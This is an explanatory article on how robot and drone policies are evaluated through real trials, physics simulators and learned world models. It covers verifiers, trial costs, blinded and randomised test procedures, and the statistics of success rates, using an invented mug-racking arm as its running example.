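# Checking what robots and drones do: real runs, simulators and learned world models

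## What is being checked, and with what

Robots, drones and self-driving vehicles increasingly run on neural networks that learned their behaviour from examples. Engineers cannot tell from a network's weights how the machine will act in a kitchen or street that is new to it. They have to let it attempt its task, or predict what an attempt would lead to, and then judge the outcome. A real attempt gives the most direct evidence, but it takes time, hardware and people. A prediction takes less of all three, but it is useful only to the extent that it matches what the machine would really have done.

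The program under evaluation is a policy. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes a policy as a mapping from human intent and the current observation to the robot's next action. This defines a policy by what it does, so both a chain of separate planning and control modules and a single large network that turns camera images directly into motor commands are policies.

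Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reserves the term for systems that take images and an instruction in ordinary language and directly generate control commands. The definition excludes models that only pick from a list of ready-made skills. This matters for evaluation because a VLA has no short list of behaviours to inspect one by one. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) divides a typical VLA into three parts. A visual encoder turns the camera image into tokens (strings of numbers that a language model can process alongside words), a vision-language backbone processes the image and instruction together, and an action head decodes the result into actions. Speech recognition first converts spoken instructions into text. *Encoded but Not in Control*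 (2026) examines instruction-following in models including two recent VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. π0.5 outputs its actions in chunks, each a short series of movements.

### The mug arm

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to make the rest easier to follow. A robot arm beside a kitchen counter has to pick up a mug and put it on a rack. Its makers have two candidate policies, A and B, and want to know which one to install and whether it is good enough. They give each policy 50 attempts on the real arm. A succeeds 45 times and B 40 times. Each attempt takes 60 seconds of acting, 100 seconds of resetting the scene and 10 seconds of judging, so the arm spends about a third of the time doing its task.

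Each of those attempts is a trial, which means one attempt at a task by a real machine. A rollout is one attempt inside a simulator or a world model. Robotics papers often use "rollout" for both. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, refers to real-world rollouts. The distinction matters because only a trial has a real outcome.

That real outcome is the ground truth, against which every other verdict has to be measured. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls physical execution the ultimate judge of a prediction's quality in robotics. Ground truth is what happened to the mug, which may differ from what somebody wrote down. If the scorer counts a mug balanced on the edge of the rack as a success and it falls a moment later, the record is wrong.

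Something therefore has to get from the outcome to a verdict, and that something is a verifier. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 of them, define a verifier as a mapping:

(context, candidate) → score

The context holds the observations, the goal and possibly the instruction. The candidate is the behaviour being judged, anything from a single chunk of actions to an entire policy. The score may be a yes or no, a number, several numbers or a probability distribution. A person watching the arm, a written rule and a mathematical proof all fit this definition. So does a judge model, a vision-language model that judges from a video whether the attempt succeeded. Wan and colleagues also include signals that a policy computes anyway, such as its own uncertainty. They find that, across these types, verdicts become less credible as they require fewer resources,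 come earlier and become more frequent. A proof holds only if its assumptions about the robot are correct, and a judge model can be wrong about what the video shows.

### One step in a simulator, one step in a world model

A rollout needs an artificial environment that produces a result for each action. The two main kinds are simulators, which compute the result from physical rules that people wrote down, and world models, which are neural networks that learned from recordings to predict the result.

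Take the moment when the arm's gripper closes on the mug. The simulator holds a list of exact quantities: the angle and speed of every joint, the position and speed of the mug, and properties that somebody entered beforehand, such as shapes, masses and friction. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter in the documentation of a widely used physics engine, sets out the calculation in detail. Much shortened, one step goes like this:

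1. Work out from the joint angles where every part is, and list the contacts. The finger pads now touch the mug's sides, and its base still touches the counter.
2. Compute the known forces, including gravity and the push of the gripper's motor.
3. Solve for the contact forces that resist the fingers' sinking into the mug and the mug's sliding between them.
4. Compute the acceleration of everything that can move.
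5. Advance the state by one small step of time.

The equation behind the fourth item is

M·a + c = τ + Jᵀ·f

where M is the inertia of the moving parts, a their acceleration, c the gravitational and rotational forces, τ the force from motors and other applied loads, and f the contact forces, which Jᵀ converts into joint coordinates. The engine knows everything except a and f. It finds f, the hard part, and then a follows.

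The length of a step is a choice. The *Numerical Methods Primer* in the documentation for DART, another engine, mentions steps of 1/1000 and 1/60 of a second and warns that large steps can miss collisions of fast-moving bodies. A finger closing at 50 millimetres a second moves 0.05 millimetres in the shorter step and about 0.8 in the longer one.

The hand-written rules also depend on numbers that people supply. Suppose (again with invented figures) that the mug weighs 0.3 kilograms and each of two fingers presses on it with 4 newtons. Lifting it takes about 2.9 newtons of friction. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the fingers can provide up to 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4 newtons, and the mug comes up. With a coefficient of 0.3, they can provide at most 2.4 newtons, and it slips. The policy does the same thing in both cases, but the verdict depends on the friction coefficient in the settings file.

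The world model in *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) handles the same moment quite differently. Its fast version takes up to twelve recent camera frames and a chunk of four actions, and generates the next four frames. Robot video for this model runs at about ten frames a second, so one step covers about 0.4 seconds, as much as 400 of the simulator's shorter steps. If the frames show open fingers around a mug and the four actions close them, the network should generate frames in which the fingers meet the sides and stop. The calculation contains no explicit mass, coefficient of friction or list of contacts. Anything the model has learned about mugs came first from 44,000 hours of first-person video of people handling things, and then from recordings of the particular robot.

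In symbols, a world model of this type draws a predicted observation from a probability distribution:

ôₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | oₜ, aₜ)

Here oₜ is what the camera shows now, aₜ the action, and ôₜ₊₁ the predicted next view. Such a model differs from an ordinary video generator because its prediction depends on the action. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) states that when a robot touches things, the prediction has to capture how the point of contact, the object's pose and the state of the gripper affect the response. If the fingers close two centimetres too high on a mug and catch only the rim, the correct prediction may be that the mug tips over. A network that instead predicts a firm grip and then a filled rack has produced a hallucinated success, which means it predicted success where the real attempt would have failed.

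A rollout chains these steps together. The policy receives the predicted view, which a simulator must first render as a camera image, and outputs the action for the next step. The length of the prediction is called its horizon. A full 60-second attempt at the mug takes 60,000 steps of 1/1000 of a second in a simulator, or 150 four-frame steps in DreamDojo. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so an early mistake can make every later step wrong.

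Researchers disagree on where to draw the line between simulators and world models. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls classical simulators "related but distinct", while Zhang and colleagues count a physics-based simulator as one form of world model. Some systems are hybrids, in which engineers replay real movements in a simulator and adjust its parameters until the simulated movements match the real ones. For an evaluator, the label matters less than where the rules come from, because that determines where to look for errors. An engineer can find a wrong coefficient of friction in a simulator's files, measure the real value and correct it. A world model's errors about friction are spread over its weights, so the practical way to find them is to compare its predictions with trials.

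The outputs differ as well. A physics engine stores the mug's exact position, so a one-line rule can decide whether the mug is on the rack. On real hardware, a camera system can only estimate that position, which is why, as Wan and colleagues point out, tests of this kind are limited to simulation. A video world model such as DreamDojo outputs pixels, so a person or a judge model has to watch the video and decide where the mug ended up. That verdict can be wrong because the world model predicted the wrong outcome or because the judge misread the video.

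One reason to use a world model is that some materials are hard to simulate with hand-written physics. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) lists deformable objects, fluids and granular materials among the things that physics engines struggle to model and learned models can approximate from data. A damp dishcloth draped over a mug is an example. The same survey treats it as an open question whether learned models capture the physical structure that control requires or only regularities in the recordings. The difference between either kind of prediction and the real machine's behaviour is called the sim-to-real gap, and neither method eliminates it.

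### Four questions that need different evidence

"Does policy A work?" can mean at least four things, and evidence that settles one of them may be nearly useless for another.

Judging whether an attempt succeeded requires an observation of the outcome and a criterion, preferably one written down beforehand. The instruction "Put the mug on the rack" doesn't specify whether a mug on its side counts, or one that the gripper chipped. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a two-armed robot has to place an energy bar on a tray. A run succeeds if it ends with the bar on the tray and the tray on the table, and collisions with other items do not count as failures. Another team might reasonably have counted them and reported a different success rate for the same runs.

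*How often does the policy succeed?* One trial cannot answer this, however carefully it is judged. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) treats the question as estimating a mean. An evaluator draws n situations at random from those the robot will face, runs a trial in each, and reports an interval that contains the true mean with high probability. A's 45 successes in 50 trials give a success rate of 90 per cent, with a standard 95 per cent interval (Wilson's) from about 79 to 96 per cent. The interval accounts only for random variation in the sample. If all 50 trials used the same white mug in good light, it does not apply to glass mugs in the evening.

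*Which of two policies is better?* This question is about the difference between A and B under the same conditions. In the energy-bar example, the evaluator did not know which policy was running and had not helped train either one. Each policy ran 12 times on one day and 8 times four days later. For the mug arm, the observed difference is 10 percentage points, and a simple 95 per cent interval runs from about 4 points in B's favour to 24 in A's. So A is probably better, but 100 trials are not enough to be sure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops procedures for analysing such comparisons as trials come in. These procedures can also use finer scores than success or failure to reduce the number of trials needed.

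An inaccurate substitute for real trials can still be useful for comparing policies. Suppose A succeeds in 70 per cent of simulated rollouts and B in 60. Both figures are 20 points off, but they put the policies in the same order as the real trials, a property called rank agreement. Ma and colleagues therefore use the correlation between predicted and real success rates, across a set of policies, as a key measure of how well a world model works as an evaluator. Even with rank agreement, the 70 per cent should not be quoted as A's real success rate.

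*How likely is serious harm?* A success rate is little help here, because it doesn't show whether A's five failures left a mug on the counter or smashed one against somebody's hand. Serious harm should also be rare, and rare events seldom occur in a modest number of trials. Even 100 trials without an injury are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an injury rate of almost 3 in 100. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three easily confused tasks: finding some failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Finding a dangerous case helps engineers fix it, but for acceptance or certification they also need the probability. Estimating it takes a model of how often each disturbance arises in use, together with either far more trials than a real arm can make or methods that deliberately sample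 the dangerous cases and then correct for that sampling.

The makers of the mug arm would do well to start with real trials, since every substitute has to be checked against them. They can work out what those trials require, then how to run and score them. Next they can consider a hand-built simulator and measure its gap to reality. They can then turn to a learned world model, the conditions under which its results are wrong, and the further risk of using it to choose or train a policy as well as to grade one. Once they know how far to trust each source, they can combine a few real trials with many rollouts and examine the rare serious failures. Finally, they can add checks on the arm itself, before and during each action, including a runtime monitor that can stop the arm or call for help. They should then be able to state what each check has established about A and B.

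## Why a real run is the reference, and what it costs

When the mug arm grips a real mug, the result depends on the mug's weight, the friction of its glaze, the wear on the finger pads, the noise in the camera image and the delay between that image and the movement. The trial includes all of these effects without anyone having to know their size or trust a model of how they interact. This is why a real trial is the reference for every other test. For the same reason, even *X2Real* (2026), which proposes a simulation benchmark, describes real-robot evaluation as direct evidence.

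Some of these effects are hard to model. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper from the group Grid Robotics, points out that cameras cannot see mass, friction or contact force, and that a robot's body changes as it works. Motors heat up over hours of operation and voltage sags under load, so the same command can produce a weaker or later movement. The paper also cites a simulated experiment in which researchers tested eight VLAs on the same tasks and changed only the hardware and setup, such as the camera mounting, calibration and gripper pads. At the most severe setting, pooled success fell from 93.2 to 50.9 per cent. That result indicates how sensitive policies can be, but not how much performance a typical robot loses to wear. A real trial includes the effects of the arm's actual wear and calibration, even if nobody has measured them.

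### What a run leaves unsettled

A trial gives the ground truth for one attempt by one machine, in the condition it was in that day. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, built a low-cost arm with one policy that puts a cube in a tray and another that takes it out. The first policy succeeded in 10 of 10 trials when a person placed the cube by hand, but in 28 of 47 when the two policies ran in a continuous loop. Ten trials are few, so luck may account for part of the drop. Both results are real, but neither is the policy's general success rate, so an evaluator has to choose which conditions to sample. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies how to spread 100 real trials over camera viewpoint, table height and object position. Ten settings of each would make 1,000 combinations, and 100 trials could cover at most a tenth of them.

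A real run produces all the side effects of the robot's actions, but the record contains only what somebody wrote down. If the score sheet has one column, "mug on rack", a scratched counter or a strained joint goes unrecorded. Rare breakages also usually won't happen in a short series of runs.

Sometimes the sensors cannot confirm the outcome. In *From Rollout to Reset*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a closed drawer, where no camera angle can show whether a lemon is inside. Their system therefore tracks the scene throughout the attempt and keeps the last valid sighting of each object. In 100 attempts across four tasks, its automatic score for how much of the task the robot had completed matched a person's annotation 90 per cent of the time and was wrong in the rest. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, judge models also tend to report success when the visual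 evidence is ambiguous.

### The cost of n trials

The cost of a test series is roughly

C = n × (a + r + d + j)

where n is the number of trials, a the average cost of acting, r of resetting the scene, d the expected damage per trial and j the cost of judging the outcome. All four have to be in the same unit, which can be money or, more simply, time.

For the mug arm, a is 60 seconds, r is 100 seconds and j is 10 seconds. A trial without damage takes 170 seconds, and judging takes up about 6 per cent of that time. The 100 trials for policies A and B take 4 hours and 43 minutes, and 169 trials fit in an eight-hour shift.

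Damage can change these times considerably. If, again with invented figures, one attempt in 200 bends the gripper and the repair takes four hours, damage adds an expected 72 seconds to every trial, which is more than the robot spends acting. The 100 trials now take an expected 6 hours and 43 minutes, and judging falls to about 4 per cent of the total. That total is an average, since about six in ten such series would finish without a bent gripper and the others would lose four hours or more.

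The acting time also depends on the policy. A poor policy generally takes longer to test than a good one, because a failing robot often keeps trying until the time limit. In Telrandhe and Sharma's first session, which had 11 attempts, successes took 18 to 40 seconds and failures ran to about 48, so the five failures used 56 per cent of the execution time. That sample is tiny, and the failures' share was 27 per cent in later sessions under the same scheduling rule, after the team had retrained one of the policies.

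*X2Real* lists manual setup, resetting, safety monitoring and success assessment among the work that a trial often requires. If somebody has to stand at the emergency stop throughout, all 170 seconds of a trial are staff time as well as robot time. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends a cost per success that includes robot-hours, human-hours and failed attempts, and warns that leaving out human effort overstates how autonomous a system is. This measure is sensible for a robot at work but can mislead in a test, because a failed trial is just as informative about the success rate as a successful one. Policy A took 189 seconds per success and policy B took 213, but each trial of either policy took 170 seconds.

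### Why proofs and programs are easier to check

Mathematics and software can mostly be checked without this expense. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a sound and deterministic verifier. Anyone can rerun it on the same file and get the same answer, because checking doesn't change the file. A language model can therefore write a thousand candidate proofs, and the 999 that fail use up only some computing time.

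A program is slightly different, because testing it usually means running it. But engineers can run it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the computing environment that they can duplicate and reset. If the program does any damage there, they can undo it by deleting the copy.

The mug arm must move a mug to the rack before an evaluator can inspect the result. The evaluator can watch the recording again, but only from the angles the cameras covered. A repeat attempt is a new event, with a slightly different starting position and slightly more worn fingers. So the expensive part of the check is running the arm.

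### Has the robot already paid for the check?

Judging takes very little of the mug arm's time. Verification in the physical world may therefore require almost nothing beyond actions already taken, but that depends on why the robot acted.

Real runs are a practical reference for tasks that the robot does anyway. Suppose the arm is installed and racks 200 mugs a day. The owners want the mugs racked whether or not anyone judges the results, the next dirty mug arrives without a reset, and any breakage is a cost of the job. Checking adds only 10 seconds of judging per mug. A week's work yields 1,400 verdicts for just under 4 hours of judging, whereas 1,400 trials run purely as tests would take 66 hours. But these verdicts cover only the installed policy, A, in that kitchen, with the mugs that people happened to use, so they give no information about policy B. They also arrive after the owners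 have accepted the risk of installing A.

The argument is weaker for trials run only as tests. Before the series starts, the makers can still save the time by not running it. Each trial's 160 seconds of acting and resetting serve only to produce a verdict. After the trial, that time can't be recovered, which is a good reason to judge the outcome carefully. Judging for 30 seconds instead of 10 adds 12 per cent to the trial's total time and makes better use of the 160 seconds already spent.

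The argument fails where the outcome is hard to judge. If the makers care about hairline cracks and an inspection takes five minutes, judging rises from 6 to 65 per cent of the time. Ding and colleagues mention a more serious case, A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that was reported to have synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds. The robots had done the physical work, but later scrutiny of how the laboratory had identified its products put the claimed successes in doubt.

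### How some projects made real attempts cheap

Researchers have sometimes collected real attempts in very large numbers, in a way that fits the cost formula fairly well. For *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) at Google collected about 800,000 grasp attempts in two months, using between 6 and 14 robot arms. The attempts were training data rather than tests of a finished policy, but each one ended with a check of whether the arm had picked something up.

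Resetting took very little work. The arms picked from metal bins whose sloped sides kept objects from getting wedged in the corners, and people only had to replace the objects and switch the system on. The system judged grasps automatically, at first counting one as a success if the fingers had stopped more than a centimetre apart. This often missed thin objects, so the team added a drop test as an extra step. The arm let go of whatever it held, and the system compared images of the bin from before and after the drop. Two years later, *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used a similar test for over 580,000 grasps, which seven robots made over several weeks.

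Damage is usually the obstacle to real runs with drones. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) used a drone with a protective hull so cheap to replace that they called the cost of a catastrophic failure negligible. The drone flew in a random straight line until it hit something, returned to its starting point and set off in another direction. It crashed 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments over about 40 flying hours, or once every 12 or 13 seconds. An accelerometer recorded the moment of impact, so judging each flight took almost no effort. The approach wouldn't work for a heavy delivery drone flying above a pavement.

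The standardised real-robot test in *RoboDojo* (2026) put π0.5 through 180 trials on 18 tasks in 202 minutes, or 67 seconds per trial including the reset. At that rate, one station running day and night would need about 20 months for 800,000 trials. If the Google arms had run around the clock, each would have made one attempt every 39 to 91 seconds. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and the Google figure is calendar time, but it does not suggest that physical attempts have become ten times faster in ten years. The large trial counts came from running more robots with fewer people attending them.

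Researchers are still trying to remove people from the process. Jiang and colleagues' system plans its own resets from a library of learned skills, such as opening a drawer or putting a lemon back on its plate. It restored the scene after 76 per cent of attempts and cut operator time by 72 per cent compared with manual resetting. *ScaleEvals* (2026) removes the reset and lets policies play continuously, with acrylic barriers to keep the objects within reach. Both approaches reduce r but do little about a, because the arm still has to move.

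### Slow attempts and late feedback

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that slow iteration of this sort is why AI has progressed so much more slowly in the physical world than in the digital one. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He gives five conditions that make a task easy to verify in this sense: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. When these conditions hold, a neural network can take many training steps, each carrying a lot of information.

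The mug arm satisfies some of these conditions. People can agree on what counts as a racked mug, and looking at the rack takes seconds. But each new attempt takes nearly three minutes to run and reset, and running several at once means buying several arms. A single yes or no is also a noisy measure of a policy that succeeds nine times in ten. Levine and colleagues ran up to 14 arms over two months and updated their network four times while collecting data. Wei's point about iteration fits the arithmetic of trials closely, though his law is a generalisation from the history of AI benchmarks, not a measured relationship, and robot learning has had other difficulties, including a shortage of data.

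A related idea appears in economics. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which AI agents do a growing share of the work and people have to verify it. Their cost of verifying a task is

c = w(S) × t / S

where t is the feedback delay, meaning the time until the true outcome becomes apparent, S is the verifier's experience and w(S) the wage that such experience commands. For a given verifier, the cost is proportional to the delay. Taken literally, a fault that shows after a week costs about 10,000 times as much to verify as one that shows after a minute, though nobody stands watching the mug all week. The economists' explanation is that the delay measures how long somebody is liable for an error that nobody has yet detected. If the installed arm chips every mug slightly and the first one cracks after a week, it has by then handled 1,400 of them.

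This is a modelling assumption, and the formula has no term for acting, resetting or damage, so it would be a poor guide to the cost of a test series. It does include the delay, which the sum a + r + d + j leaves out. Catalini and colleagues also allow for the fact that an experienced person can sometimes foresee how a task will turn out without waiting for the result. This is why their formula divides by S, although faster experts may charge so much more that the saving disappears.

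### A verdict after the act cannot prevent it

Some outcomes of a real run are unacceptable, even if they are judged quickly and accurately. If policy A swings a mug into somebody's face, the trial shows that A is dangerous only after the person has been hit. In an essay announcing a research lab for the safety of physical AI, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson say the most dangerous property of such systems is that they act directly on their surroundings, often with irreversible consequences. One of their examples is a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. They also note that many unsafe situations cannot ethically be reproduced in the real world.

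For failures like these, no value of d is acceptable, so the trial should not take place and will provide no ground truth. An evaluator can put a padded dummy where the person would be, but the verdict then depends on the assumption that the dummy moves and gets hurt as a person would. The dummy is a model of a person, so the test loses the appeal of a real run, which is that it needs no model.

Less dramatic changes can be irreversible too. A person can put the mug back on the counter after each trial, but the wear on the robot's fingers remains. By the end of Levine and colleagues' data collection, the grippers had worn so unevenly that they differed visibly in shape. The last trials in a long series therefore test a somewhat different machine from the first ones.

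### Cheaper verdicts and what they are worth

Evaluators therefore face the trade-off between availability and credibility that Wan and colleagues found in their survey of verifiers. Availability is how cheap, early and frequent a verifier's verdicts are, and credibility is how much an evaluator can learn about the task itself from a high score.

A trial scored by a careful person is near one end of this range. It takes a lot of effort and gives only one final verdict, after the attempt is over. A policy's own estimate of its uncertainty is near the other end, since it is available at every step with almost no extra effort but describes the policy rather than the mug. This trade-off generally holds, but there are exceptions. In a simulator, for instance, a rule that uses exact object positions can be accurate and take little effort to run, although the mug is a simulated one. Wan and colleagues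 also observe that robots often need a verdict before the task is finished, because a single wrong action can ruin it or damage the hardware. A trial's final outcome comes too late for that, however credible it is.

A learned world model again makes it possible to check an action without performing it. The model generates a predicted outcome that a person or judge model can assess, so a bad candidate wastes only computing time. Nothing breaks, and resetting means reloading the starting image. Suppose generating a full attempt takes 20 seconds and judging it still takes 10. Each verdict then takes 30 seconds instead of 170, more computers can produce more verdicts in parallel, and all of this can happen before the real arm moves. Judging now takes up a third of the time, which gives evaluators a much stronger reason to automate it.

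But that verdict is about a predicted mug. If the model has the friction wrong, every one of a thousand rollouts will repeat the error. It takes real trials to find out for which tasks and conditions, and how far ahead, the predictions match what the arm would really have done.

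## Running and scoring trials on real hardware

The makers of the mug arm can bias a comparison of policies A and B without meaning to, mostly by making decisions after they have seen some results. A sound procedure settles those decisions first:

1. Write down what counts as success, including the time limit.
2. Choose the starting conditions and record them, so that both policies can face the same ones.
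3. Run A and B in random order from each starting condition.
4. Hide from the person scoring the trials which policy is running.
5. Log every attempt, including the aborted ones, and note how each failure happened.
6. Report an interval and the number of trials with every success rate.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM team, 2025) is one of the more careful published examples of testing on real hardware. The team tested whether a policy first trained on many tasks does better than one trained on a single task. It trained its multitask policies, which it calls large behaviour models, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. It then ran 1,800 blind trials on pairs of real robot arms, with 50 trials for each combination of task, policy and test condition.

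### The criterion and the starting conditions

For the mug arm, a usable criterion might be that the mug stands upright on the rack, the gripper has let go, and the mug is still there five seconds later, all within 60 seconds. The Toyota team found that the time limit can change a result considerably. On a task that required turning a mug the right way up, the team's policies succeeded more often on the real robot than in its simulator. The simulator stopped each attempt at a fixed time, whereas a human operator decided when to end a real one. When the team applied the simulator's limit to the recorded real trials, their success rate fell to a level similar to the simulator's.

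Changing the success criterion after the trials is worse than choosing a slightly odd one beforehand. Suppose policy A succeeded with 45 mugs and policy B with 40, but five of A's mugs ended up on their sides while all of B's stood upright. A wins by five if mugs on their sides count as successes, and the policies tie at 40 if they don't. Either rule is defensible, but someone who hopes A will win shouldn't choose between them after seeing the videos.

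The same problem arises when a team can choose among several measures of success. The Toyota evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each trial, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple, and the team calculated a milestone score, the share of milestones the robot had reached. Five long tasks were new to the multitask models. Fine-tuned versions of those models had a significantly higher success rate than single-task policies on two of these tasks and a significantly higher milestone score on four. The team reported both measures, but a team that picked its measure after the trials could have chosen whichever result it preferred.

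Starting conditions need similar care. The Toyota evaluators saw a picture of the desired scene laid over the live camera image, and moved the objects until the two matched. This makes comparisons fair but doesn't ensure that the chosen scenes are representative. The team aimed for tasks on which policies would succeed about half the time, because differences between policies show up best there. It warns that a wider or narrower range of starting positions can easily change the absolute success rates.

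Suppose A succeeds 98 per cent of the time when the mug is near the arm and 58 per cent when it is at the far edge of the counter. If four-fifths of the trials place the mug near the arm, A's expected success rate is 90 per cent. If the trials are split evenly, it is 78 per cent. To predict how A will do in a particular kitchen, its makers have to find out how often people there leave mugs in each place.

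### Random order, hidden names and a complete log

Heat and wear build up during a long test series and can distort a comparison. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) ran one policy through nine batches of 50 attempts at opening a drawer, over about 11 hours. Scores were similar for the first seven batches but began to fall after about eight hours. The researchers attribute the drop to overheating motors in their inexpensive arm, and now pause for 20 minutes every six hours. If the makers of the mug arm ran all of A's trials in the morning and all of B's in the evening, hot motors or changing daylight could make B look worse than it is.

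The Toyota team dealt with drift by grouping its trials into bundles. In each bundle, every policy ran once from the same starting condition, in random order, so changes in lighting and wear affected the policies about equally. The random order matters even with only two policies, because if A always ran first, B would always run on a slightly warmer arm.

Hiding the policy's name from evaluators helps prevent bias in how they score a trial, how exactly they put the mug back between trials, and when they decide an attempt is hopeless. Blinding isn't perfect, because someone who has watched one policy for an hour may recognise how it moves, but it takes little effort.

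The log should include attempts that ended early, because how they are counted can change the success rate. When AutoEval tested a robot on putting a toy aubergine in a sink, many attempts ended in motor failure after the arm hit the scene too hard. The system reran those attempts and reported only trials without motor failures. This is reasonable if the motors are at fault, but it overstates the success rate of a policy that causes the collisions. If A's 45 successes in 50 came after the makers had discarded six attempts in which A jammed the gripper against the rack, counting those six as failures would give 45 in 56, or 80 per cent.

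In one part of *RoboColosseum*, a large shared evaluation, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted an attempt as a failure, with no partial credit, if an evaluator stopped it because it might damage something. They stopped one policy's drawer test after a single trial for safety reasons and scored the remaining 24 trials as zero. The rule is harsh, and those 24 zeros come from trials that were never run, but it doesn't reward dangerous behaviour.

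It is also useful to record how an attempt failed. Nguyen and colleagues tested several policies on closing a laptop. One touched the lid and began to lower it in all 25 trials, but failed to get it halfway down in 24. Another got the lid nearly closed in 24 trials and fully closed in seven. Knowing where each policy got stuck helps an engineer much more than knowing their success rates, which were 0 and 28 per cent.

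### What 50 trials can show

Policy A succeeded in 45 of 50 trials, which gives an exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95 per cent confidence interval of about 78 to 97 per cent for its true success rate. If the true rate were at the lower end, the chance of 45 or more successes would be 2.5 per cent. If it were at the upper end, the chance of 45 or fewer would also be 2.5 per cent. B's 40 successes give an interval of about 66 to 90 per cent.

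These intervals overlap, but the Toyota team points out that a direct test can still find a significant difference between two policies. Fisher's exact test doesn't find one for the mug arm. If A and B were equally good, a gap of at least five successes in either direction would arise about 26 per cent of the time, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance.

Even if both policies started from the same 50 positions, a paired comparison of A's 45 successes with B's 40 can't reach significance at the usual 5 per cent level in an exact two-sided test. Only the positions where one policy succeeded and the other failed help show which is better. The strongest case for A is that it succeeded wherever B did and in five more positions. If the policies were equally good, all five would favour the same policy about 6 per cent of the time, as often as five tosses of a fair coin all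 match. Every other way of arranging the 45 and 40 successes gives weaker evidence.

The test was too small from the start. If A's true rate is 90 per cent and B's is 80, a comparison with 50 trials each has less than a three-in-ten chance of finding a significant difference. The chance of detecting a difference that really exists is the test's power, and researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent. The approximate number of trials per policy is

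n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With 0.9 and 0.8, n is 199. The 398 trials would take the mug arm almost 19 hours, not counting any damage. To tell 90 per cent from 85, the makers would need nearly 690 trials per policy, because the squared difference in the denominator makes small gaps very expensive.

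Measuring a single policy's success rate accurately also takes many trials. In a blog post about a simulation benchmark, NVIDIA calculates that an observed success rate of 90 per cent has an exact confidence interval of 80.5 to 95.9 per cent after 70 attempts, and 88.0 to 91.8 per cent after 1,030. For nine successes in ten attempts, as a demonstration might produce, the interval is about 56 to nearly 100 per cent.

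Perfect scores can be especially misleading. In RoboColosseum, the policy π0.5 put a mug on a coaster in 25 of 25 trials. Nguyen and colleagues report a success rate of 100 per cent with a standard error of zero, but the usual formula always gives zero when every trial succeeds. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval extends down to about 86 per cent. Two other policies succeeded 14 and 12 times on the same task, a difference too small to show that one is better than the other.

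Testing many tasks also makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance. If two policies are equally good on 20 tasks and the makers test each task at the 5 per cent level, they have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. The Toyota team used stricter tests when it compared more than two policies on a task, but says it did not correct for the number of tasks in a plot. Its results pooled over tasks are therefore more convincing than its result on any single task. When pooled, the results showed that the fine-tuned multitask policies did significantly better than the single-task ones on both familiar and new tasks.

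These results apply only to the particular trained networks that ran. The Toyota team notes that its analysis leaves out the randomness of training, so a second training run of the same method might score differently. After the trials, the team also discovered that an error in its code had scaled some of the training data wrongly. Repeating the real trials was too expensive, so it checked the effect with a smaller experiment in simulation.

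### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Running all 398 trials is unnecessary if one policy is obviously better after 40. But repeatedly running an ordinary test and stopping as soon as the difference is significant raises the false-alarm rate above 5 per cent, because that rate applies to a single look at the data. Each further look is another opportunity for a false alarm, and stopping at the first favourable result rules out later trials that might even out a lucky streak. With five evenly spaced looks, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14 per cent, and with ten looks to about 19.

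A sequential test sets a stricter threshold to account for repeated looks at the results. One simple version works like a series of bets. The makers run policies A and B in pairs, starting with a score of 1. They multiply the score by 1.5 when only A succeeds and by 0.5 when only B succeeds, and leave it unchanged when both succeed or both fail. If the policies are equally good, the two multiplications are equally likely, so the expected score stays at 1.

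A score that is never negative and has an expected value of 1 has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, the makers could stop whenever the score reached 20, and their average would exceed 1. They can therefore check the score after every pair and declare A better as soon as it reaches 20, while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5 per cent.

Suppose that only A succeeded in seven of the 50 pairs and only B succeeded in two, which fits the totals of 45 and 40. The score is then 1.5⁷ × 0.5², or about 4.3, and the test continues. If the true success rates are 90 and 40 per cent and the attempts in each pair are independent, the test stops after about 17 pairs on average. With rates of 90 and 80 per cent, it takes about 180 pairs on average. So sequential testing saves a lot of work when one policy is clearly worse, but much less when the two are close.

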